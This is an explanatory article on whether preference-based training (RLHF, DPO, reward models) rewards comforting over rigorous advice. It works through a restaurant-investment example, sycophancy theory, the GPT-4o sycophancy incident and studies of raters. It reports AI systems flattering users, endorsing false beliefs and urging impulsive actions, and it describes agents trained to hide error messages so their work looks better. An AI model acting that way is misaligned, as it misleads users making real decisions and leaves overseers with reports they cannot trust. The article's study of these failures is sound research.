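# Preference-based training and the trade between epistemic rigor and user comfort in hard decisions

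## How models are trained on human preferences, and what rigor and comfort mean

Preference-based training shapes an AI language model using people's judgments of its answers. Developers show a rater two or more answers to the same prompt, record which one the rater prefers, and adjust the model to make answers of that kind more likely. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), helped turn raw text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT. The method suits tasks where people can recognize a good answer but can't specify in advance what makes it good. However, users now bring assistants many questions where a person can read two answers carefully and still not know which is right. Critics suspect that on these questions the method rewards whatever is pleasant to read.

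Suppose a user with $80,000 in savings wants to put $60,000 into a restaurant a friend is about to open. The user describes the friend's long experience as a cook and the street where the restaurant will be, and asks whether the plan is sound.

An assistant could reassure the user that they have clearly thought this through, that a skilled cook and a trusted friend make a strong start, that every business carries some risk, and that with a written agreement things should work out. In a rigorous reply, the assistant would tell the user that the plan doesn't look sound from what they have described, because three quarters of the savings would be in one small business with no easy way to get the money out. It would ask what the user would live on if the money were lost, whether the $60,000 is a loan or a share, and whether the friend's budget could cover a slow first year. It might suggest a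 smaller stake.

Now a rater compares the two replies, which are both fluent and polite. The rater can easily tell which one would be nicer to receive, but will find it very hard to tell which is right about the restaurant, because the rater has never met the friend or seen the lease, and the restaurant hasn't opened.

A question is unverifiable when the rater cannot check the answer at the moment of judging. Four different obstacles can cause this, and the restaurant has all of them:

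- Missing expertise. Someone who has never read a commercial lease won't spot a ruinous clause in one.
- Missing time. An accountant could test the friend's budget in an afternoon, but probably not in the few minutes a comparison takes.
- An unknown future. Nobody can say yet whether the restaurant will survive.
- Contested values. How much financial risk a friendship is worth is something two well-informed people can disagree about indefinitely.

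When raters lack expertise, specialists can help, and when they lack time, longer reviews can. When a judgment depends on an unknown future, raters can wait or simulate what happens. These methods don't settle disputes about values, though a good answer can still show the user what the choice depends on. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the difference between preferences and facts with two AI-written poems about an optimistic goldfish. Asking which poem is better is a different kind of question from asking who the president is. Raters also struggle when right answers exist. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they often disagree on complex reasoning and coding tasks, which limits what any model can learn from their choices.

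### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text. The resulting base model continues text instead of answering it. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, which completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida and a law on internet gambling. Given the restaurant question, a base model might write the rest of a forum thread.

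Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers assemble prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate them. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training process later developers followed, used roughly 10,000 such examples. Tülu 3, an open recipe that the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024, used about a million, most of them written by other models. If the example answers are soothing, the model can learn to soothe users before any rater has compared answers. This is partly why researchers dispute how much of that tendency comes from the later stages.

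The fine-tuned model then writes several answers to each of many prompts, and raters choose among them, often using a scale that runs from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Developers commonly reduce each rating to a win and a loss before training, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. The winning answer may also be wrong, because, as Lambert stresses, the "chosen" answer is only better than the alternatives shown. If both replies to the restaurant investor were reassuring, one of them would still win.

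Developers use these choices to train a reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned model retrained to output one number for any answer. Answers that raters would probably prefer get higher numbers, and a formula relates the gap between two answers' scores to the odds that raters would prefer one over the other. The score combines whatever influenced the raters, such as accuracy, length, warmth and formatting. When raters couldn't tell accurate answers from ones that only looked accurate, the reward model can learn little about the difference from their choices.

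Policy optimization trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model is called the policy, and is treated as a probability distribution over possible answers. It generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more probable. This cycle repeats many times. Optimization pressure is how strongly the process pushes toward high scores. Because the score only approximates what developers want, too much pressure produces answers that score well without being good. To limit this, developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model.

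Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) explains that DPO rewrites the RLHF objective so that developers can train the policy directly on the preference pairs, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Comparing the two answers seems to matter a great deal. In the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), on an open model family from the Allen Institute, continuing supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers lowered scores on every task in the evaluation, while DPO, which also used the rejected answers, produced gains. A model trained with DPO learns from whatever separates the two answers in a pair, so if the main difference is that the preferred answer is more comforting, the model learns to give more comforting answers.

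Many recent models then go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's output. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the examples of checking whether a math answer matched, whether software tests passed, and whether an agent found a fact. Nobody can write such a program for the restaurant, so although this stage may improve the model's reasoning in general, it gives no direct signal about whether that investor got good advice. Real pipelines are also messier than a list of stages suggests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process in which developers repeatedly update the preference data, reward models and safety policies.

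In RLHF, AI judges now often replace human raters, largely because they cost less. Lambert estimates that a single human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and an AI comparison less than a cent. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) cites work by Lee and colleagues in which AI feedback performed about as well as human feedback, though the tests covered summarization and dialogue rather than high-stakes decisions such as what to do with life savings. Some preference pairs are made without any judge. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that for 125,000 of Olmo 3's pairs, a larger model wrote every preferred answer and a much smaller one wrote every rejected answer.

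Companies can also give the judge written standards. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses its statement of principles directly in training, including to rank responses. Other developers write a rubric, which is a checklist for each prompt. A rubric for the restaurant question could award points for asking about the lease. An AI judge may well have more relevant knowledge than a typical rater, and it doesn't get tired. But it can't know how a decision will turn out or settle a question of values, and it has biases of its own. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, and AI data is the reverse. The leading labs have not disclosed how they balance the two.

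### Rigor and comfort

To measure whether training trades rigor for comfort, researchers have to identify both in the text of answers. A rigorous answer is calibrated, states what is unknown, considers plausible alternatives, and corrects false premises. If the investor writes that restaurants run by experienced cooks hardly ever fail, a rigorous answer disputes that claim instead of relying on it.

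A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. Of a hundred answers that it gives with 70% confidence, about seventy should be correct. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the document behind the rankings that Azar reported, Anthropic asks for something close to this. The model's confidence should rest on evidence and sound reasoning, and the model should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. A single reply cannot show calibration, because one failed restaurant doesn't refute a forecast of 70% success. A researcher needs many answers and their outcomes, which a rater lacks on an unverifiable question. The other three signs of rigor are visible in one reply, even to a rater who doesn't know how the restaurant will do.

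Comfort also has observable signs. Reassurance means telling the user, with more confidence than the evidence supports, that a belief, plan or situation is fine. Premature closure means settling on one answer before asking for missing facts or weighing alternatives. An instant "don't do it" counts as much as an instant "go ahead", because part of the comfort is having the matter decided. Softened uncertainty is harder to notice. It means mentioning a doubt in a way that makes it seem less serious, such as saying "every business carries some risk" instead of telling the user that they could lose $60,000.

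Comfort overlaps with sycophancy, which means flattering users or endorsing their stated or implied views in ways that conflict with accuracy or sound judgment. The overlap is only partial, because a reply can comfort a user by disagreeing with them. If a user writes "I'm afraid this is a mistake" and the model answers that there is nothing to worry about, the answer both reassures and contradicts the user. Studies of sycophancy therefore measure only part of comfort. The closest existing measures are probably in the ELEPHANT benchmark, which *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) applies to open-ended advice. ELEPHANT scores whether a reply emotionally validates the user, avoids direct guidance, or accepts the user's premise instead of challenging it.

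Validation alone is weak evidence that advice is bad, because kindness is often warranted. Anthropic gives the example of a person whose pet died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done something differently. The company doesn't want its model to claim that nothing could have been done. The model can still be kind without hiding the answer. It can point out that things are clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, and that the owner's grief reflects how much they cared.

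Warmth and reassurance can even occur entirely separately. Lambert contrasts two replies to someone panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt one opens with "You'll be fine", a prediction made without evidence. The warm one acknowledges the stress, suggests one practice run and some rest, and predicts nothing. So a study that measures comfort by counting friendly phrases will include warm replies that offer no reassurance and miss blunt ones that do. A reply to the restaurant investor can admire their loyalty to a friend as long as it doesn't weaken the warning about the savings.

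Hedges, the wordings that signal doubt, can mislead in the same way. "There are many factors to consider, and it depends on your circumstances" sounds careful and avoids an unwelcome judgment. Anthropic calls deliberately vague answers given to placate people "epistemic cowardice" and counts them as a breach of honesty. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models (2025), includes a case similar to the restaurant example, in which a user asks whether to buy a certain stock. A reply that only disclaims expertise and lists generalities violates the rules. In the acceptable reply, the assistant also declines to give direct financial advice, but it tells the user that broad index funds serve most people better than individual stocks, offers to make the case for and against, and suggests talking about what drew the user to the stock.

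Still, an assistant is sometimes right to withhold a verdict. In the same document, OpenAI approves of an answer to "Should I break up with him?" that begins "Only you can decide what's right for you". The answer to that question depends on the user's own values. A vague answer is cowardly rather than respectful when the assistant has something definite and relevant to tell the user, as it did when three quarters of someone's savings were at stake.

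### From the rater's choice to the user's decision

The suspicion that preference-based training favors comfort over rigor is really a chain of four claims:

1. Raters who cannot check an answer tend to prefer the more comforting one.
2. Reward models trained on their choices give comforting answers higher scores.
3. Training against those scores makes the policy more comforting than it was.
4. Users who get the comforting answers make worse decisions.

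Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze how a bias toward agreeing with a user's false belief could travel from raters' choices into the reward and then into the policy. They also point out that a checkable reward, such as a test suite, favors wrong answers only when somebody has specified it badly, whereas a learned reward that favors agreement may have no bug and may accurately record what raters chose.

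Each step could fail separately. Paid raters have no savings at stake, so they may not be drawn to a comforting answer as the investor would be. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, given the risk of sycophancy. The reward model might learn some difference between the answers other than how comforting they are. The policy might have been just as comforting before preference training, which is roughly what Yang and colleagues argue about sycophancy. Users might also discount the advice or ask someone else.

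One public incident seems to show part of the chain. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model even validated doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that the update's changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it can favor agreeable answers. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the standard evaluations looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it.

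The incident fits the first three links reasonably well, with two reservations. The new signal came from users rating replies to their own questions, and they have more reason than hired raters to enjoy agreement. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI offered only an early assessment of how the changes combined, without separating the effect of the user ratings. The incident provides no evidence on the fourth link, because OpenAI reported whether people liked the model but not what they went on to decide.

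## Theory of when approval favors the comforting answer

A mathematical theory covers the middle of this chain, from raters' choices to the scores a reward model would learn from them and how the policy would then change. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the fine-tuned model answers the restaurant question by reassuring the investor 30% of the time and challenging the plan the other 70%. Raters who see one reply of each type choose the reassuring one 60% of the time.

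### From choices to scores

Most reward models rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from pairwise comparisons. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) is the reward, or score, of answer A, and exp(r) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power r. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Only the gap between two scores matters, because adding the same amount to both leaves the probability unchanged. Rearranging the formula gives the gap as the logarithm of the odds:

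r(A) − r(B) = ln( P / (1 − P) )

If 60% of raters prefer reassurance and 40% prefer the challenge, the odds are 1.5, so reassurance scores ln 1.5, or about 0.405, higher. This gap doesn't depend on why the raters chose as they did. It would be the same if reassurance were the better advice and 60% of raters had noticed.

### From scores to behavior

Developers then train the policy to earn high scores without drifting too far from where it started. For each prompt, they want the policy π that maximizes

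average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The base policy π₀ is the model as supervised fine-tuning left it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀. It takes the answers that π gives and averages the logarithm of how many times likelier π is to give each one than π₀ was. The number β sets the optimization pressure. When β is large, drifting costs little and the policy can chase the reward. The best possible policy has a simple form:

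π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all the answers add up to 1. In this idealized picture, training only reweights answers that the base policy could already give.

If the challenge scores 0 and the reassurance scores 0.405, then at β = 1 reassurance has a weight of 0.30 × 1.5 = 0.45, against 0.70 for the challenge. The trained model therefore reassures 0.45/1.15 of the time, or about 39%. At β = 5 the multiplier is 1.5⁵, about 7.6, and reassurance rises to about 76%, so training has turned a modest majority among raters into a large one in the model's replies. If raters had instead preferred the challenge 60% of the time, reassurance would have fallen to about 5% at β = 5.

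These values of β are also illustrative, since β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores, but the pattern is general. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey that applies voting theory to model training, warn that errors that look minor in the scores can become large in the policy. The result also applies to DPO, because *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) rearranges the same formula to express the reward in terms of the policy. Its β is the reciprocal of the one here, so a larger value there means that training changes the model less.

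### What training amplifies

Shapira and colleagues use this formula to work out which behaviors become more common. Let g be any bounded measure of a behavior, such as 1 if a reply reassures the user and 0 if it doesn't. Their central result is

change in average g = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

The covariance, Cov, is taken over the replies that the base policy would give, and is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. A behavior therefore becomes more common exactly when the replies that show it tend to have larger exponential weights. For the restaurant at β = 1, dividing the covariance of 0.105 by Z, which is 1.15, gives 0.091, the rise from 30% to 39%. The paper is about agreement with false beliefs, but g could equally mark reassurance or premature closure.

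For a behavior that a reply either shows or doesn't, the result becomes

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share of base replies that show the behavior, and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(βr) among replies with and without it. The term p(1 − p) shrinks toward zero as p approaches 0 or 1. This is why training barely moves a confident base policy. A model that reassured the investor only 1% of the time would do so about 1.5% of the time at β = 1.

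That protection is weaker than it looks, because training multiplies the odds of reassurance by the same factor wherever they start. At β = 5, the same model would reassure about 7% of the time. Confidence can also preserve a bad habit. If a model had learned from soothing example answers to reassure 99% of the time, it would still do so more than 98% of the time at β = 1, even if 60% of raters preferred the challenge. Shapira and colleagues have in mind a model that has a settled, correct answer to a factual question, whatever the user believes. A model probably has no such answer about a restaurant that hasn't opened.

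When β is small, the exponential weight is close to 1 + βr, so the condition reduces to comparing average scores. Shapira and colleagues define the mean reward gap as the average score of agreeing replies minus the average score of correcting ones. If this gap is positive, light training makes agreement more common.

Developers can also use a reward model without changing the policy at all, by generating N answers and returning the one with the highest score. This is best-of-N sampling, and a similar result holds for it:

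change in average g = N × Cov(g, U^(N − 1))

U is the share of base replies that score no higher than a given reply, so selection favors top-scoring replies more strongly as N grows. In the restaurant example, every reassuring reply outscores every challenge, so best-of-N returns a challenge only if all N replies are challenges. Since 70% of base replies are challenges, the user gets reassurance with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, when N is four. Only the ranking of the scores matters, so a 51% preference among raters would have the same effect as a 60% one. Real scores vary within each group and overlap between groups, which weakens the effect.

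### Which comparisons create the gap

The mean reward gap must come from the raters' choices. A choice between two reassuring replies can't favor reassurance over challenge, so Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one reply agrees with the user and the other corrects them. They calculate the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply in each mixed pair, then average these across all mixed pairs. When the Bradley–Terry formula describes raters correctly, this average, called the mixed-pair bias statistic, equals the mean reward gap.

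Reassuring replies can win most comparisons against challenging ones and still score lower on average. Suppose nine in ten of the model's reassuring replies beat a challenge 60% of the time, and the tenth is so glib that it wins only 1% of the time. Reassurance still wins about 54% of comparisons. But a 1% win rate means a score 4.6 below the challenge, which lowers the average gap to about −0.09, so very light training would make reassurance slightly rarer.

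At β = 1, however, reassurance in this example rises to about 37%. Training has almost eliminated the glib replies and made the better-written reassurance more common. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that the direction of change can reverse as β grows, because the exponential weights depend increasingly on the highest-scoring replies. So the mean gap, the easiest quantity to measure, may be a poor guide to how heavily optimized models behave.

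Raters' choices may also fail to fit any set of scores, for instance if they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The paper gives a four-answer example in which the mixed-pair bias is positive (0.32) but the learned gap is negative (−0.07). The prediction is reliable only when the bias is large compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters lean toward agreement. A rater may like a supportive reply without sharing the user's belief, or may share the belief and reward the reply that confirms it. If the second reason matters much, models trained on ratings from people who wrote the prompts should be more sycophantic than models trained on ratings from independent raters. The thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o update came from users rating replies to their own prompts, but Shapira and colleagues offer this prediction as a conjecture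 they didn't test.

### When only some raters can check

So far the raters have been interchangeable. Suppose instead that some of them can check the advice, perhaps because they have run restaurants, and that these raters choose reassurance only 10% of the time. The others choose it 70% of the time. If a share c of raters can check, the overall share of choices for reassurance is

0.10c + 0.70(1 − c) = 0.70 − 0.60c

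Reassurance wins more than half of comparisons when c, the share of informed raters, is less than a third. With one informed rater in six, it wins 60%, as in the original example. With half of them informed, it wins 40%, and training at β = 5 cuts reassurance to about 5%. On these invented numbers, developers wouldn't need every rater to be an expert, but a small expert minority would have little effect on the direction of training.

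A reward model has no information about which raters were informed. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this kind of missing information hidden context. They prove that standard reward learning ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. In their hypothetical example, a college admissions assistant learns mostly from high-income users, who would rather read about topics other than the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The assistant learns to give less information about the grant, which helps most users slightly but greatly harms those who needed it.

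The Borda count can also fail to reflect how strongly people feel. In the restaurant example, raters' choices imply a score gap of −2.2 for the informed raters and only +0.85 for the others. If those gaps were averaged, reassurance would lose once 28% of raters could check, compared with 33% under the Borda count.

Halpern and colleagues add that when there are more than two answers, the Borda count favors broadly acceptable answers over ones that divide raters, and the classic complaint is that this rewards blandness. A reply such as "it depends on your circumstances" might do well because neither group of raters strongly objects to it.

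Halpern and colleagues also note that many developers keep only the majority verdict on each pair. If five raters, each with the original 60% preference for reassurance, voted on each restaurant pair, reassurance would win the majority on about 68% of pairs. The gap would nearly double, to 0.77, and at β = 5 the model would reassure about 95% of the time instead of 76%.

### A test on factual questions

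Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement. They took questions from factual benchmarks and added pressure from the user. In one prompt, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. In others, the user disputes the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies by giving a model opposite instructions. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the replies.

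Corrections scored higher on most prompts, but agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of them. On those prompts, optimizing for the reward models' scores would push a model toward confirming a mistake. The share of such prompts was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than fifteen times as many parameters as the smallest.

The researchers then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N sampling on a different model's replies. As N grew, sycophancy rose where the gap was positive and fell where it was negative, as the theory predicts. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because the same reward model both defined the groups and selected the replies, but it does show that a gap measured on artificial replies carries over to replies that another model wrote without such instructions. That second model was also more sycophantic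 after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning alone.

The 30–40% figure has several weaknesses. The instructions for agreeing replies forbade any hint that the user might be wrong, so those replies may have sounded more assured and encouraging, and the researchers didn't control for tone or length. The reward models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and companies often use much larger ones. At least one prompt, which asked for the model's favorite color and suggested blue, had no misconception to correct. Most importantly for advice, the questions had known answers. The share might well be higher where raters can't look anything up, but this test can't show whether it is.

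### Penalizing agreement

The theory also suggests a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty λ from the score of every reply that agrees with a false belief. The goal is to choose λ so that training leaves the rate of agreement where it was. The penalty multiplies the average weight of agreeing replies, m₁, by exp(−βλ), so after training the share of replies that agree is

p × exp(−βλ) × m₁ / ( p × exp(−βλ) × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀ )

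This equals the original share p exactly when exp(−βλ) × m₁ = m₀, which gives

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

If m₁ is already smaller than m₀, no penalty is needed. In the restaurant example, λ is 0.405, equal to the gap, and the model still reassures the investor 30% of the time. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that don't raise agreement, the penalized policy stays closest to the ordinary trained policy, so it should lose as little as possible of what training was meant to achieve. They also derive a single penalty for all prompts, since a separate one for each would be impractical, but they didn't train a model with either.

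Papadatos and Freedman tried something similar earlier, in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to detect sycophancy inside a reward model, and subtracted its output from the reward. To test this, they requested feedback on 300 poems in prompts where the user said they liked or disliked the poem. With best-of-N sampling on the ordinary reward, the feedback followed the user's opinion more closely as N grew, up to 32. With the penalized reward, it followed the user's opinion less.

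This method depends on an accurate detector, and Papadatos and Freedman caution that probes can be brittle. The restaurant reply about a skilled cook and a trusted friend making "a strong start" never states that the plan is sound. If the detector doesn't count such replies as agreement, training penalizes only open endorsements and moves the model toward implied ones. Shapira and colleagues raise this problem, noting that users often leave their stance implicit and that optimizing against a flawed detector tends to exploit its errors.

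Penalizing a model for agreeing with a user's false belief is difficult on questions whose answers can't be checked, because somebody has to know that the belief is false. A developer can look up whether muscle turns into fat, but not whether a particular restaurant will fail. Penalizing all agreement would avoid this problem, but it would also discourage the model from telling people when their plans are sound.

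### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, start from a different weakness in raters. Their raters want the right things but see only part of what an AI system did, such as a log of its work. They fill in the rest with a guess and choose whatever looks better given that guess. RLHF then trains the system to maximize how good its work looks instead of how good it is. Two failures can follow:

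- Deceptive inflation. The system looks better than a truly optimal one would, and raters overestimate its work by more.
- Overjustification. Raters underestimate the system's work by less, but the work itself is worse because the system spent effort on proving itself.

Lang and colleagues consider cases where what happened fully determines what raters see. They prove that a system that looks optimal to raters but isn't must then show at least one of these failures, compared with a truly optimal system that doesn't look optimal to raters. In their example of inflation, an agent installing software can suppress error messages. A rater who sees no message doesn't know whether the installation failed silently or the agent never tried it. In one simulation, the rater thought a concealed failure was as likely as not, and training still taught the agent to hide its errors.

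In the example of overjustification, the rater distrusts a lack of output, so the agent produces long logs that nobody wants to read, just to show that the installation worked. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting on the past week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

In advice, deceptive inflation might mean leaving out a doubt the rater wouldn't have thought of. Overjustification might mean giving fifteen considerations and a page of caveats, so that the risk of losing three quarters of the savings is hard to find. Trusting raters reward replies that show no problems, but suspicious raters may reward a display of rigor that does little for the user, so raters who can't see everything won't always push a model toward comfort.

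Someone comparing two replies about the restaurant has read both in full, so the problem is mostly that they may lack the competence to judge them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the theory to this case. Its example is a rater who can read every line of an attempted mathematical proof but can't tell whether it is correct. The paper proposes modeling what the rater believes the AI did and attributing the approval to that believed behavior. If a rater approved of a reply because they thought the AI had weighed the risks, training should reward weighing the risks, whether or not the AI did so in that reply.

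That requires knowing what raters believe, and even perfect knowledge might not be enough. In the software example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons can reveal how much the rater would mind the suppression. Lang and colleagues accounted for the rater's beliefs in four small simulations, and this led to the best behavior in three. Another approach is to let raters see more before they judge, for example by waiting until the result of the advice is known.

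### The sign and size of the gap in real data

This theory cannot show whether raters prefer the comforting answer, or by how much. Only data can show that. The restaurant model became far more reassuring when 60% of raters chose reassurance, and far less when 40% did.

The data so far are mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to measure how strongly replies agreed with users in three sets of human comparisons. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in the first two, close to the invented 60% above. But much of that agreement was with users who were right. On moral claims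 that the grader judged invalid, the difference was +23.4 points in one dataset and −2.3 in another, so even the direction of the preference depended on whom the developers had asked and how.

A measured gap in agreement between preferred and rejected replies may not predict the result of training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* applies Shapira and colleagues' measure of agreement to the preference pairs used to train Olmo 3. Preferred replies agreed with users no more than rejected ones did, with a mean difference of −0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1. When exactly one of the two replies endorsed a false premise, that reply was preferred only 10.6% of the time. Yet after DPO on this data, the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers when a user objected rose from 12% to 32%, although the mean gap implied no increase in sycophancy.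 The theory treats each prompt separately and assumes unlimited comparisons for each. Real models generalize from one prompt to another, and this one seems to have learned to abandon correct answers from pairs that didn't visibly reward doing so.

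## Studies of what raters reward when they cannot check the answer

Much of the direct evidence on how raters choose comes from three studies published in 2023 and 2024. They used models that are now several generations old, so their figures for models are out of date, but raters' habits have probably changed less.

### Persuasive errors and honest corrections

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons that Anthropic published in 2022. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic, or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature changed the odds that raters preferred a reply, with the other features held constant.

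The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the strongest predictors, though authoritativeness was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthful replies were also more likely to be preferred. No single feature shifted the probability that a reply was preferred by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. GPT-4 labeled the replies for truthfulness, so errors it missed were counted as true. The regression also didn't separate agreement with users who were right from agreement with users who were wrong.

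A second test removed that ambiguity. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. One reply corrected the user and explained why. The other agreed with the user. To make it convincing, the researchers told a model to deceive people, sampled 4,096 replies, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty by the probability that Claude 2, then Anthropic's main model, assigned to each being true. "Climate change is a hoax" was among the easiest, and "the sun is yellow when viewed from space" was among the hardest.

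Five crowd workers, told not to look anything up, compared each pair of replies, one correcting a misconception and the other agreeing with it. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model used to train Claude 2 also usually preferred the correction when it included an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it preferred the false reply 45% of the time. When the correction was only "I don't think that's right," with no explanation, the model preferred the false reply 95% of the time. The 95% figure may reflect a preference for explanation more than for agreement.

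Sharma and colleagues used this reward model to choose the best of 4,096 replies from the model they had told to deceive. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen replies were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for a selector that took a truthful reply whenever one existed. In tests with an ordinary assistant, best-of-N selection reduced two kinds of sycophancy, but some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The model was already sycophantic when that training began.

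The human result is weaker evidence about comfort than it first appears, because the crowd workers didn't hold the beliefs themselves and a misconception such as the sun being yellow offers little comfort. The test shows that people who can't check an answer are open to persuasion by a deliberately deceptive opponent, which an ordinary assistant isn't. The "hard" misconceptions were also only relatively hard, since Claude 2 gave 84% of the misconceptions less than a 5% chance of being true.

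### Errors that raters miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked what an overall quality score measures. One group of crowd workers scored 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked ten kinds of error in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered a text's score the most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source material lowered it much less.

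The researchers then varied the tone. They instructed models to write either authoritatively or in a cautious and uncertain way, collected another 1,500 texts, and carefully checked a subset themselves. These are the shares of texts in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Tone | Crowd workers | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
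| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers counted the fewest errors in the cautious texts, but the crowd workers counted the most in them. A developer who trusted the crowd workers would have concluded that assertive writing was the most accurate.

Crowd workers could have checked for these errors, and the instructions told them to use Google or Wikipedia. But the job paid 60 pence per pair of texts, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, so the typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two texts for seven kinds of error. Most people apparently judged the texts by how they sounded. Tone might matter even more on a question that no search could settle, though this experiment didn't test that.

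Raters' overall impressions also affected the errors they marked. When Hosking and colleagues showed crowd workers a reply that belonged to a different prompt, the workers marked it as less factual, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. People who had just looked for specific errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely, so having raters fill in a checklist before they give an overall score may be an easy improvement.

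The researchers acted as their own experts, which is a limitation. The cautious texts also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. Assertiveness scores correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, but raters may have either liked the assertive tone or found good texts more assertive.

### Hedged, plain and emphatic wording

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four preference datasets for hedges such as "I'm not sure" and emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain". Both were slightly more common in rejected texts, so the results don't show a general preference for confidence. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones, and emphatic phrases appeared in 2.95% and 2.72%, respectively.

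In direct comparisons, raters preferred plain statements with no marker of confidence. These won 9% more often than emphatic texts and 9% more often than hedged ones. Emphatic texts beat hedged ones by 8%.

The penalty for hedging was small, but training can enlarge it. If 9% means that plain texts won 54.5% of comparisons and hedged texts won 45.5%, their scores differ by about 0.18. The idealized formula for policy optimization, exp(βr), multiplies this difference by β, so at β = 5 the odds of hedging fall by a factor of exp(5 × 0.18), or about 2.5. A model that hedged 30% of the time before training would hedge about 15% of the time afterward.

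Two details weaken the evidence. One of the four datasets is synthetic, so people didn't make all the choices. The phrase search also can't detect warnings. It counts "I'm not sure" as a hedge but misses "you could lose the whole $60,000," which the restaurant investor needs to hear.

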